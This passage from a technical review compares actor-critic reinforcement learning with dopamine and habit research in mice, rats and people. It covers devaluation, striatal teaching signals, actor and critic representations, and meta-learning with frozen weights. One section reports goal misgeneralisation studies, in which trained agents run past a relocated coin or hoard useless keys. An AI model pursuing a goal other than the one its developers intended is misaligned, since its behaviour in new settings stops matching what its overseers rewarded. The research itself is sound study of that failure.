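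Coddington and colleagues fitted two models with equal numbers of free parameters to this behaviour. One learned to predict reward, and the other adjusted the behaviour directly with a REINFORCE-type rule. The policy model fitted significantly better, improving the log likelihood (a measure of how well a model predicts the data) by about 253 on average. This supports direct policy learning over value learning, but it does not support the claim that mice learn without any expectation of success. In the larger network model they built next, each update depends on how quickly the mouse collected the water relative to the performance expected from its current policy. This expected performance is a baseline, which the network derives from its own policy output without a separate critic.

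In this larger model, dopamine sets the size of each update but not its direction. Coddington and colleagues found a way to test this. A mouse that licks in advance is already doing nearly as well as it can, so chance mostly makes the result worse than expected. When the mouse hasn't licked in advance, chance mostly makes the result better. Extra dopamine on trials with advance licking should therefore mainly enlarge updates that discourage licking, and the mouse should lick less. If dopamine were a reward-like signal, the same treatment should make the mouse lick more.

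The experimenters used light to roughly double the dopamine response to the water. Five mice received this boost only on trials where they had licked in advance, and six only on trials where they had not. By the end of training, the first group licked less in advance than the second, as the learning-rate model predicts. Four other mice received a much stronger boost after advance licking, which increased their licking. So dopamine in natural amounts acted like a learning rate, while in large amounts it also acted like a positive error. Coddington and colleagues point out that strong stimulation is common in the field, which may have made dopamine look more like a value-learning signal than it normally is.

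One small result bears directly on whether a policy needs its teaching signal to run. In a later session with trained mice, the experimenters boosted dopamine at the start of the tone on randomly chosen trials. The mice licked 2.3 times a second with or without the boost. This resembles what Salla and Stepputtis proved for a trained actor, but it is only an observation in one task, and other experiments have linked dopamine to movement and motivation.

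These mice also kept all the brain systems they had learned with, so the study can show how a policy may form but not how it would perform if learning stopped. It also casts doubt on the mapping of actor and critic onto the brain, since Coddington and colleagues place the ventral striatum in the actor.

### A teaching signal for repetition

The value-free account needs a signal that strengthens actions because the animal has taken them. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a good candidate in the tail of the striatum. Their mice heard a burst of overlapping tones and went to a left or right port for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low.

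Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked reward. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and did not significantly change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. This response shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation. Greenstreet and colleagues call this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly the situation predicted it. In the repetition rule, it corresponds to the term 1 − H(s,a), which shrinks as a habit forms.

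Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum while a mouse made a particular choice gradually taught the mouse to favour that choice during a session, but did not bias its choice on the stimulated trial itself. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no effect. The mice also did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that they did not find it rewarding.

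A repetition signal can't teach a task alone, because at first the animal has only random choices to repeat. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a repetition learner stayed at chance, an actor-critic agent learned the task, and an agent with both learned it fastest. Results in mice matched this pattern. Eleven mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than ten controls and reached a lower peak. Temporarily silencing the tail's output neurons had no effect early in training, but began to affect choices once the mice were right about 65% of the time. In expert mice, silencing the whole tail impaired performance, but silencing a more central part of the dorsal striatum did not.

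Control therefore seems to pass from a system trained by reward to one trained by repetition. To model this, Greenstreet and colleagues let the actor's weights decay once reward prediction errors became small. The expert agent then loses its actor but keeps its critic and its repetition-trained policy. Developers who deploy an actor alone do nearly the reverse. The default policy of Moskovitz and colleagues, which also learned by copying the choices of another part of the agent, is a closer artificial counterpart to the tail of the striatum.

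Greenstreet and colleagues came close to freezing a policy in mice by blocking NMDA receptors in the tail of the striatum. Many connections between neurons need these receptors in order to change. Expert mice performed as well as before, while mice still in training learned less. The learned policy could evidently run while learning in the tail was blocked, although the rest of the brain could still learn.

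This is strong support for a value-free teaching signal, and less clear support for a value-free policy. Greenstreet and colleagues themselves say that the tail's associations can be thought of as storing long-term "value", because the mice first took these actions in pursuit of reward. Their experiments did not include a devaluation test either. The expectation that these habits would survive devaluation comes from models. (The same region, in the same mice, also responded to threats, and other laboratories have read its dopamine as a threat prediction error. How the two signals coexist is still open.)

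### People who repeat their mistakes

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) looked for value learning in seven human datasets with 594 participants in total. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. Each block contained two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. People can remember what worked for two pictures, but working memory can't hold everything for six, so a slower kind of learning should take over. Most researchers have assumed that this slower learning acquires values from prediction errors.

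Collins checked this by looking at mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys. A person who learns from negative feedback should avoid the wrong key they have already tried, so their next mistake should more often be the other wrong key. Participants showed this tendency when there were few pictures. With six pictures, it disappeared in four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks. Late in learning, participants in two datasets were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make the other one.

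None of the models that combined working memory with value learning reproduced this pattern, even when the value learner ignored negative feedback entirely. The best model replaced the value learner with a process that treats "incorrect" as if it were "correct", so it strengthens wrong choices as well as right ones, much like the repetition rule. The same kind of model was also the best in a version of the task with unreliable feedback, which 34 of the participants played.

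On its own, this habit process performs at chance. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, adding a working memory that does track outcomes was enough to raise performance above chance. Working memory steered choices towards the better option, the habit process copied those choices, and its policy came to resemble a reinforcement learner's. Researchers who fitted a standard value-learning model to such data could easily mistake the habit process for reinforcement learning.

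Collins's results favour the value-free account of the slow process, at least in this task, but don't rule out value learning elsewhere in the brain. A model combining working memory, habit and value learning fitted less well than the best model, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and Collins accepts that value learning might show up more clearly in other designs. Morris and Cushman, whose task did reveal cached values, expect human habits to combine several strategies.

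*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) supports half of Collins's account. Its computer-generated models of a four-option task worked well when the latest reward overwrote the chosen option's value, as in working memory. But the values of the unchosen options drifted gradually towards an average of recent rewards. That slow process depends on reward, unlike the one Collins describes.

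Collins did not remove anyone's working memory after training, so it's unclear how well the habits would have done alone. The simulations suggest that the habits could hold a decent policy by the end of training. A person left with only the habit process would still differ from a frozen actor, because every new choice would strengthen whichever key they pressed.

### Silencing the critic

A closer parallel to a deployed actor would be an animal whose critic has stopped working. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv suggest that cocaine can produce something like this in rats. They compare the actor to a player and the critic to a coach, who can tell the player before the game ends whether a move was good.

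Their argument rests on an experiment by Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2007) with 22 rats, some of which had received a course of cocaine one to three months earlier. The rats learned to respond after an odour that signalled sugar and to hold back after one that signalled bitter quinine. Later, the two odours swapped meanings. In rats that had not received cocaine, neurons in the ventral striatum distinguished the odours before the rats responded accurately, and neurons in the dorsolateral striatum began to do so only as accuracy improved. In the cocaine group, the ventral neurons as a population did not distinguish the odours, while the dorsolateral neurons distinguished them slightly better than in the other rats. The cocaine group still learned new pairs of odours but adjusted to far fewer of the swaps.

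Takahashi and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, the critic gives every situation the same value, so V(s') and V(s) cancel and the prediction error is just the immediate reward. That would be enough to learn the odour task, where sugar or quinine follows at once. In the lever box, an actor trained on immediate reward alone would never learn to press. Collecting a pellet would give an error of 1 every time, however predictable it had become, so the preference for collecting it would keep growing. Such unusually strong preferences might explain the trouble with swaps. In the second, cocaine destroys the prediction error, and some other system must have learned the odours.

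The odour task can't distinguish between these explanations, and a damaged critic may not be the cause of the impairment. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that removing part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, restored normal performance on swaps after cocaine. The rats also received cocaine before they met these odours, so their actors learned with a faulty critic, whereas a deployed actor learned with a working critic and lost it afterwards.

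Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007), in *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, interfered with the ventral striatum after training. Their rats learned to choose between two odours in a Y-shaped maze over three sessions of 20 trials, then took a test in a fourth. The experimenters injected either muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, or AP-5, which blocks a common form of change in the connections between them.

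| Treatment | Ventral striatum (supposed critic) | Dorsal striatum (supposed actor) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons silenced during training | Still impaired at a drug-free test | Near chance in training, 83% correct at a drug-free test |
| Connections unable to change during training | Still impaired at a drug-free test | No effect |
| Neurons silenced only at test | Mild impairment | Mild impairment |
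| Connections unable to change only at test | Accurate but slower | Not reported |

The ventral striatum was clearly needed for learning, as a critic should be. Silencing it at test also caused a mild but significant drop in accuracy (P = 0.013, with 11 treated rats and 8 controls), which would not have happened if it were only a critic. The region therefore seems to play some part in choosing as well, and Atallah and colleagues call it a "director".

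The dorsal results are even harder to fit to a standard actor. Rats that trained with a silenced dorsal striatum were right only 54% of the time in their third session. Without the drug, they matched the controls within the first five trials of the test. That was too soon for them to have learned the task during the test, so they must have learned it earlier, outside the dorsal striatum. Silencing the dorsal striatum after normal training did little harm. Atallah and colleagues propose that repeated pairing of situation and response had by then stored the habit in the cortex, which would again be learning by repetition, but they did not test this directly.

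### A critic that responds before it relearns

In the lever box, a cached critic kept its high estimate of the lever's value until a press led to the devalued pellet. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) tested whether dopamine in the ventral striatum shows the same delay.

The researchers trained 20 rats to expect a food pellet after a five-second tone. They then measured dopamine in 14 of the rats during three tones without pellets, before and after a half-hour break. During the break, the rats got pellets, their ordinary chow or nothing to eat. Each rat went through all three conditions on different days.

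After either kind of meal, the tone produced less dopamine than after a break without food. With pellets, dopamine was already lower at the first tone, before the rats could experience the tone and the unwanted pellet together. A cached critic that responded only to the tone would not have changed so soon.

The rats may not have been thinking ahead to a particular food, though. Eating chow lowered the dopamine response to the tone about as much as eating pellets did. If the rats had been planning, pellets should have lowered it more, because the rats were then tired of that food as well as full. Being full may have reduced the dopamine response to any food cue. Pellets still released as much dopamine as before, and the response to the tone recovered within two pairings of tone and pellet. Robke and colleagues conclude that dopamine follows a mixture of cached and model-based rules, or that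 these categories don't suit it well.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found further signs of inference. They used sensory preconditioning, in which rats first learn that one neutral cue leads to another and later that the second leads to reward. When the first cue returned, dopamine in the ventral striatum reflected its inferred value, although the rats had never received a reward after it.

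Both results concern the brain's critic and don't show what the actor stores. Robke and colleagues found that a meal reduced lever pressing in eight rats, but the rats kept receiving pellets, so this was not an extinction test. The results weaken one inference from brains to artificial agents, because a rat's critic may adjust as soon as the rat is full, whereas a saved critic network can change its estimate only if it receives hunger as an input or trains on the devalued pellet.

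### Where the comparison with a frozen network fails

Animals keep learning during every test, and a drug such as AP-5 blocks learning only near the injection site. If a habit survives, some part of the brain may therefore have been maintaining or rebuilding it. This can't happen in a frozen actor, because its weights stay as they were when training ended.

The mice and people studied by Li and Daw, Coddington and colleagues, Greenstreet and colleagues, and Collins all kept their critics, so they could still evaluate outcomes while choosing. Even when drugs, including cocaine, disrupt the supposed critic, other systems can compensate, as Takahashi and colleagues suspect happened in their rats. A deployed actor usually has no such backup, so good behaviour in a damaged brain is weaker evidence that the policy can work without a critic than the same behaviour in a network would be.

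The most awkward difference between animals and artificial agents is that nobody knows exactly which neurons to remove from an animal. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) compared signals for action value, state value and policy in neurons of the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. It used the sum of two action values as a stand-in for state value and their difference as a stand-in for policy. With levers worth 1.0 and 0.6, the sum would be 1.6 and the difference 0.4. Most neurons that tracked an action's value also tracked the sum, the difference or both. Silencing a region of such neurons would disturb value and policy together, so a change in behaviour could come from either. A network with separate actor and critic doesn't have this problem, but one with a shared trunk may have a similar one.

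## Game-playing networks whose actor and critic disagree

Researchers can compare an artificial agent's actor and critic in the same situation because they know which layers produce the critic's estimate and which produce the actor's choice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for a video game and reports that the actor and critic had learned different things. Goal misgeneralisation, the subject of the paper, occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts competently but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

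### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark of games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives the only reward, 10. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end but mostly ignored the coin.

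Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

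The network could have learned to seek the coin if the training levels had required it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In training, the coin and the wall at the end of the level had always appeared together, so the critic could predict the reward from the wall alone. When the researchers traced which parts of the image most affected the estimates, the wall appeared to matter more than the coin,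 although they accept that the coin may have had some influence.

They then made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the agent kept moving right. An agent that sought the situations its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to pursue a different goal, moving right. But the actor could behave this way without having a goal. In training, moving right was usually the better action, including beside the wall, where it collected the coin. The agent never saw anything beyond the wall, so it had no chance to learn to stop. The critic's high estimate at the wall reflected the reward that usually followed under a policy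 that kept moving right, not the value of staying there.

The actor and critic conflict only if the choice depends on the critic's estimate of the next situation. Suppose the estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 just beyond it. With the γ of 0.999 used in training, the step through the wall gives a prediction error of:

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 6 - 9 \approx -3$$

An agent that used its critic to look ahead would avoid this step, and an agent that was still learning would become less likely to repeat it. A frozen actor doesn't compute the error, so we would expect the 114 crossings from an actor that works without its critic. They don't rule out a separate estimate of value inside the actor, such as one that keeps rising towards the right.

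### Two heads on one trunk

Langosco and colleagues describe the actor and critic in this experiment as small networks on top of a shared trunk of image-processing layers, so both received the same features at every moment. Their disagreement must have arisen above the trunk, where each used those features differently.

The shared trunk also rules out the explanation that the crossings happened because the actor had no information about the wall. The critic's estimate rose at the end of the level, so the trunk's features must have distinguished that place from others. The actor received the same features, which value prediction had helped to train, but the agent still didn't stop where the critic's estimate was highest.

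In ordinary levels, the actor may still have relied on some of the same features as the critic. Moving right also brings the agent closer to the wall, so the experiment can't distinguish the two behaviors until the agent gets there.

### Spare keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze of keys and chests. Moving onto a key adds it to the agent's inventory, and moving onto a chest uses up a key and gives a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

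Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible, with occasional visits to chests. A stored preference is one of at least two mechanisms that could produce this behaviour. Suppose that in a training level the agent is next to a key, picks it up half the time and otherwise never returns. If each key eventually opens a chest worth 1, the value V of being next to the key is 0.5 (ignoring discounting and other keys), and picking it up has an advantage of +0.5. Many such updates would produce a strong preference for moving onto keys. In a test level, the agent would then move onto a spare key without estimating what it was worth.

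The other mechanism is an estimate of value inside the network. The actor might have learned to represent each extra key as worth about 1 and to choose the route with the highest total. This estimate would have been accurate throughout training and wrong only for spare keys. Such an agent would also collect all the spare keys, and either mechanism could respond to a picture of a key as if it were a real one.

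The experiment can't distinguish between these mechanisms because both predict the same actions, and the researchers recorded only the agent's actions and reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic's output only in CoinRun. A high output for spare keys would not have shown which mechanism was at work, since the CoinRun actor walked past the place its critic rated highest. Researchers would have to find an estimate in the actor's own activity that rose with each key, change it and see whether the agent took a different route. Even if it did, they would have found a mistaken estimate of what keys lead to, which is different from valuing keys for their own sake.

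Unlike the frozen actor in the lever box, this agent had the information it needed to respond correctly, because the screen showed the inventory and every remaining key and chest. A policy could have learned to ignore spare keys, but the training levels never required it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a similar maze in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until the second kind made up about 10% of its training levels.

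Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found it hard to say exactly what goal such an agent has. Picking up a second key on the way to a chest can be the best choice even if only chests matter, because it saves a trip later. They settled for measuring the average number of keys the agent carried, since it could never use more than three in the key-rich levels.

Agents built on language models can show a weaker version of the same behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always solved mazes where it needed a key to open a door. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts. In another maze with two paths, it picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts.

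### Separate networks

If the actor and critic have separate networks, errors in value prediction never directly change the actor's features. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) examines what each network then learns. It compares agents with shared and separate networks, trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games.

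Their main tool was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the moments in a game lead to a reward. A feature that always shows whether a reward is coming carries one bit of information about it. A feature that is wrong 11% of the time carries half a bit, and one that is wrong half the time carries none.

Garcin and colleagues sampled 4,096 moments of play after training and estimated four kinds of information in the features. They defined value as the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, not the critic's estimate of it. The table shows their results for PPO as changes from the features of a shared trunk.

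| What the features carry information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward the agent will go on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this pattern fits the two networks' different jobs. Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imagined factory where an agent accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The agent gets more reward for correct decisions than for mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor needs only information about whether the current part is defective to choose correctly. The critic also needs the number of parts left, which depends on the level, to predict future reward. Features that were ideal for the critic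 would not be enough for the actor to choose correctly.

The actor's 37% gain in information about value is the one unexpected figure. The number of parts left affects V(s) but not the right decision. The separate actor needed this information less than a shared trunk does and wasn't directly trained to represent it, yet its features contained more of it.

### Where the extra information came from

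The separate networks were connected only through the advantages, which were calculated using the critic's estimates and used to train the actor. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways this could have increased the value information in the actor's features. The advantages might have taught the actor to extract the same information as the critic. Or they might have changed the agent's behaviour so that it reached situations whose images contained more information about value, which would increase the amount in the actor's features even if the actor had become no better at extracting it.

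To distinguish these explanations, Garcin and colleagues divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the images it received. The ratio was 89.3% for the shared features (standard error 2 points) and 90.1% for the separate actor's features (standard error 4 points), which is not a significant difference. They conclude that the critic influences which data the agent collects, and that their results appear to rule out a transfer of knowledge to the actor, at least in PPO.

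The size of the gain supports them. Since the shared features captured 89.3% of the available information, even perfect extraction could have added only about 12%. The rest of the 37% would have to come from the images, which on these figures contained about 36% more information about value. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over many games. The method also sometimes underestimates the information in images, which would make the captured share look too high, so better extraction could have added more than 12%.

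The critic can change what the agent sees without making it a better player. When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an extra training objective that made its features reflect differences in value, the images usually contained more information about value, while scores generally fell. Better play could also have changed the images for the agents with separate networks, which scored higher, because an agent that survives longer sees different parts of a game.

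The shared and separate networks also differed in how many passes they made through each batch of experience. The shared network made three, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic made nine. Some of the differences in the table may come from the number of passes rather than the architecture.

Newer work shows that a critic can strongly influence learning through the advantages alone. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic a label for the level the agent was playing and gave the actor nothing extra. The better of two designs raised the average score on new levels by 40.8% across the 16 Procgen games.

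One of the paper's examples has two levels with three actions each. The actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one. If the agent chooses at random, a critic that can't tell the levels apart predicts 0.5 in both. The error, which is the reward minus the prediction, is then positive for the worst action in the easy level (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1) and negative for the best action in the hard level (0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1). A critic that knows the level predicts 0.8 and 0.2, so these errors become −0.2 and +0.2, and training makes the worst action in the easy level less likely and the best action in the hard level more likely.

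For any fixed policy, the two critics produce the same average update. Liu and colleagues prove that in simple tasks like this one both agents eventually learn the best policy, but can follow very different paths to it. Each update affects which actions the agent tries next, so the critic also affects the agent's later experience. An actor frozen partway through training could therefore show a large effect of its critic without having copied any of the critic's estimates.

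### Training value into the actor on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately transfer what the critic has learned. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, introduced a method with separate policy and value networks, plus an extra value head on the policy network. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the two networks train separately with PPO, usually for 32 rounds. In the second, the policy network learns to predict value from all the data collected in those rounds, by minimising:

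$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V_{\text{head}}(s) - V_{\text{target}}(s)\big)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

averaged over the stored situations. The first term is the extra head's error in predicting value, and reducing it changes the features that the actor uses. The second is a penalty for changing the action probabilities, whose size β controls. If the probabilities stay the same, the penalty is zero however much the features have changed.

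The extra value head exists only to train these features. Developers could delete it along with the whole value network, and the remaining actor would keep features trained directly on value. The second phase changes these features by training them to predict value, but just afterwards the agent plays almost as it did before. Any benefit has to come later, when new policy updates use the features.

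Cobbe and colleagues found that this method needed less experience than PPO to learn nearly every Procgen game. *DNA* (2022) describes a similar method, which trains the policy network to match the value network's predictions. The rationale is that learning values is less noisy than learning a policy, so the value network may find features that would help the actor.

Another design lets the critic use the actor's features without changing them. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), the critic takes as input the state of the environment and the actor's summary of past observations, but only the policy gradient trains the layers that produce the summary. Such a critic could predict reward well from the state alone, so its accuracy would not show that the actor's features contained information about value.

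| Design | What trains the actor's features | What deleting the critic removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk | Policy updates and value errors together | The value head |
| Separate networks | Policy updates | The whole value network |
| Phasic policy gradient | Policy updates and value errors in turn | The value network and the extra value head |
| Critic that reads the actor's features without changing them | Policy updates | The critic's own layers |

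Researchers disagree about whether actors benefit from value training. Cobbe and colleagues say that sharing features between the actor and critic is critical in Procgen, based partly on a comparison of PPO with shared and separate networks. Garcin and colleagues found that PPO did better with separate networks, even against a shared network with four times as many parameters. The number of training passes may explain some of the disagreement. Cobbe and colleagues found that one pass is nearly always enough for the actor once the critic trains separately, and that extra passes mainly help the critic. The separate networks that did well used one pass for the actor and nine for the critic. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that separate networks did not always bring substantial gains unless the agent collected data on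 a large scale.

Garcin and colleagues suggest that phasic policy gradient works because its second phase uses large and varied batches. Value training improved the agent only when the batches were large, and large batches should favour features that are useful across levels. They think it matters more that the features apply to many levels than that they concern value. In their tests, phasic policy gradient with separate networks captured 94.1% of the available information about value, slightly more than the 90.1% for PPO. It captured much more of the information about which level the agent was in (75.5% against 52.3%), and capturing this information can encourage an agent to memorise its training levels.

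### Information that the actor may not use

Even without any value training, the separate PPO actor's features captured about 90% of the available information about value. The actor does not necessarily compute an estimate of value, because the mutual-information method detects any statistical relationship between features and later reward, however the actor uses those features. In CoinRun, for example, reward gets closer as the agent moves right, so a feature that recorded only how far right the agent had got would carry a lot of information about value. An actor could use such a feature to time its jumps without ever using it to estimate value.

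The actor did not reliably play better with more value information or worse with less. When Garcin and colleagues trained the actor's features to reflect differences in value, scores generally fell. Training the features to predict what would happen next in the game generally reduced the value information they carried, but scores tended to rise for phasic policy gradient and a close variant. In that variant, the share of value information that the actor captured fell from 92.3% to 80.9%. At least some of the value information in an actor's features therefore seems unnecessary for good play, though the actor may depend on the rest.

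None of these experiments devalued an outcome. In CoinRun the coin moved but was still worth 10, and in the maze every chest still gave a reward. The failures show what an agent does when familiar cues stop predicting reward, but not what it does when the reward itself loses value.

A more direct test would remove the information about value from a frozen actor's features, leave everything else intact and check whether the actor's choices changed. This would be difficult in Procgen, where value is closely tied to position, nearby danger and progress through the level. Removing all the value information would probably remove some information about these too, and the agent might play worse only because its features no longer encoded its position.

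## Policies that evaluate outcomes inside their own activity

Freezing a policy fixes its weights, but its internal activity still changes with every input. Training may have shaped the weights so that this activity tracks recent rewards or predicts where each possible action would lead. Such a policy could change its choices when circumstances change, without further learning or a critic. This makes it the main exception to the comparison between a deployed actor and a habit.

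### Learning with frozen weights

Jensen's two-lever network follows a model from Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In most of their simulations, the agent is a recurrent network of 48 units whose action and value outputs share all the layers below them. Its input includes its last action and reward, and the reward probabilities change with every training episode.

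A fixed preference for one lever is useless in this kind of training, because each lever is the better one about half the time. Prediction errors therefore favour weights that make the next choice depend on what has happened so far in the episode. After training, the process runs like this:

1. The network pulls the left lever and gets a reward.
2. Its next input includes "left" and "1", which shifts its activity.
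3. The shifted activity raises the preference for the left lever.
4. If later pulls on the left go unrewarded, the activity shifts back and the preference falls.

The weights stay the same throughout. When a new episode begins, the activity returns to its starting state and the network has to find the better lever again.

How the network uses rewards depends on the tasks it trained on. A network trained on pairs of levers whose reward probabilities always added up to 1 found the better lever faster than one trained on unrelated levers, because a failure on one lever was then evidence in favour of the other. In another task, the probabilities sometimes held steady for 100 trials and sometimes reversed every 25. The network responded more strongly to each result when the probabilities changed often, and about 37% of its units tracked how often they changed. Suppressing the two units that tracked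 this best made the network adjust more slowly, so their activity helped control its choices.

Brains may divide learning in a similar way. Jensen describes a 2023 experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Learning between sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons there, while learning within a session depended on the region's recurrent activity.

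### The two-step task

Wang and Kurth-Nelson also tested their network on a version of the two-step task that Morris and Cushman adapted for people. The agent chooses A or B. Each choice leads to its own screen 80% of the time and to the other choice's screen 20% of the time. One screen gives a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial.

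Suppose an agent that doesn't know which screen is the good one chooses A, lands on B's screen and gets a reward. As in Morris and Cushman's task, a cached-value learner would tend to repeat A, while an agent that keeps track of the screens should switch to B:

- The reward makes it 90% likely that B's screen is the good one, or 88% after allowing for a swap before the next trial.
- A visit to B's screen should then pay with probability 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.80, and a visit to A's screen with probability 0.20.
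- Choosing B is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68, and choosing A is worth 0.32.

The trained network switched in this way when Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested it with frozen weights. They also calculated prediction errors from the network's value output. The prediction errors of a planner that knew the task's structure accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors. Those of a cached-value learner accounted for almost none of it after the researchers removed the variation shared with the planner's errors.

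Those figures come from the critic's output, but the actor's output uses the same recurrent activity. That activity must contain information about which screen is currently good, and deleting the value output would not remove that information.

The network could be looking ahead, or it could be inferring which screen is good and then applying one of two learned responses, "choose A" or "choose B". Models of both strategies fitted the network's choices about equally well, so the result does not prove that it looks ahead.

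Either strategy could pass a kind of devaluation test. Suppose the experimenter interrupts an episode when B's screen is 88% likely to be the good one, places the agent directly on that screen twice and gives no reward. An ideal tracker's estimate of that probability would fall to about 45% after the first visit and 8% after the second. It would then choose A at the first opportunity, even though choosing B had not led to a bad outcome. The trained network might do the same, but its training included no trials that skip the first choice.

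The test has to suit what the network can observe. If the devaluation happened in a separate episode, the network would retain no trace of it when it chose. If the experimenter made the pellet worthless but the reward input was still 1, the network would behave as before. In a standard extinction test, the missing rewards would soon reduce pressing whether or not anyone had devalued the pellet, so only the first few presses could reveal a difference.

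### Rewards that change in every episode

The supplementary material for the same study includes a simulation much closer to devaluation. The agent moved around a fixed map of 32 situations, with two possible actions in each. One situation was worth 5, ten were worth 1 and the other 21 were worth −1. The researchers shuffled these rewards for every episode. The network received the full list of rewards as input, had five steps to process it, and then took five actions.

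There were more than a billion possible arrangements, far more than the training episodes, so the network couldn't have memorised a response to each one. Its weights were frozen, yet it came close to the best possible score on arrangements it had never seen. It did better than an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward and one that used the successor representation, which caches expected outcomes. The network's value output also became steadily more accurate over the five waiting steps, before it had acted or collected any reward, so it must have been computing future reward from the list.

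This network should pass a devaluation test on its first choice. If the situation worth 5 became worth −1, the list would show the change and the network would probably take another route. But the network needs to observe the current worth of every outcome, in the form it trained on. If the experimenter changed the reward but not the list, the network would still head for the situation that used to be worth 5.

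Neither account of habit describes such an agent well. Its weights hold a map and a procedure for using whatever rewards the input shows. A cached value is stored in the weights, but this agent's values exist only in its activity and last no longer than the episode. It is less certain that the actor's choices depend on the same estimate as the value output. Testing that would require changing the estimate inside the network and seeing whether the route changed too.

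### An actor that still needs its critic

In one simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson gave the actor and critic separate recurrent networks and sent the actor the prediction error instead of the reward. They wanted to model the possibility that dopamine gives the brain information about recent rewards as well as training it.

The agent chose between a safe lever that always gave 1 and a risky lever that gave 4 half the time in some episodes and one time in eight in others. The risky lever's average reward was therefore 2 or 0.5. With the weights frozen, the researchers subtracted 4 from the prediction error whenever the risky lever gave a reward, and the agent chose that lever less. When they added 1 to the error each time the lever gave nothing, the agent chose it more. Experiments that blocked or triggered dopamine in rats had produced similar shifts. Researchers would usually attribute those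 shifts to changes in the connections between neurons, but the simulated agent's choices shifted while its connections stayed fixed.

A developer could not simply delete this critic. Salla and Stepputtis's proof that a critic's outputs don't affect a frozen policy depends on the actor never receiving them, and here the actor needs them as input at every step. Giving the actor the raw reward instead might not work, since it was trained on prediction errors. For example, once the critic had learned to predict a reward of 1 from the safe lever, that reward would produce an error near 0.

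### Plans in a box-pushing game

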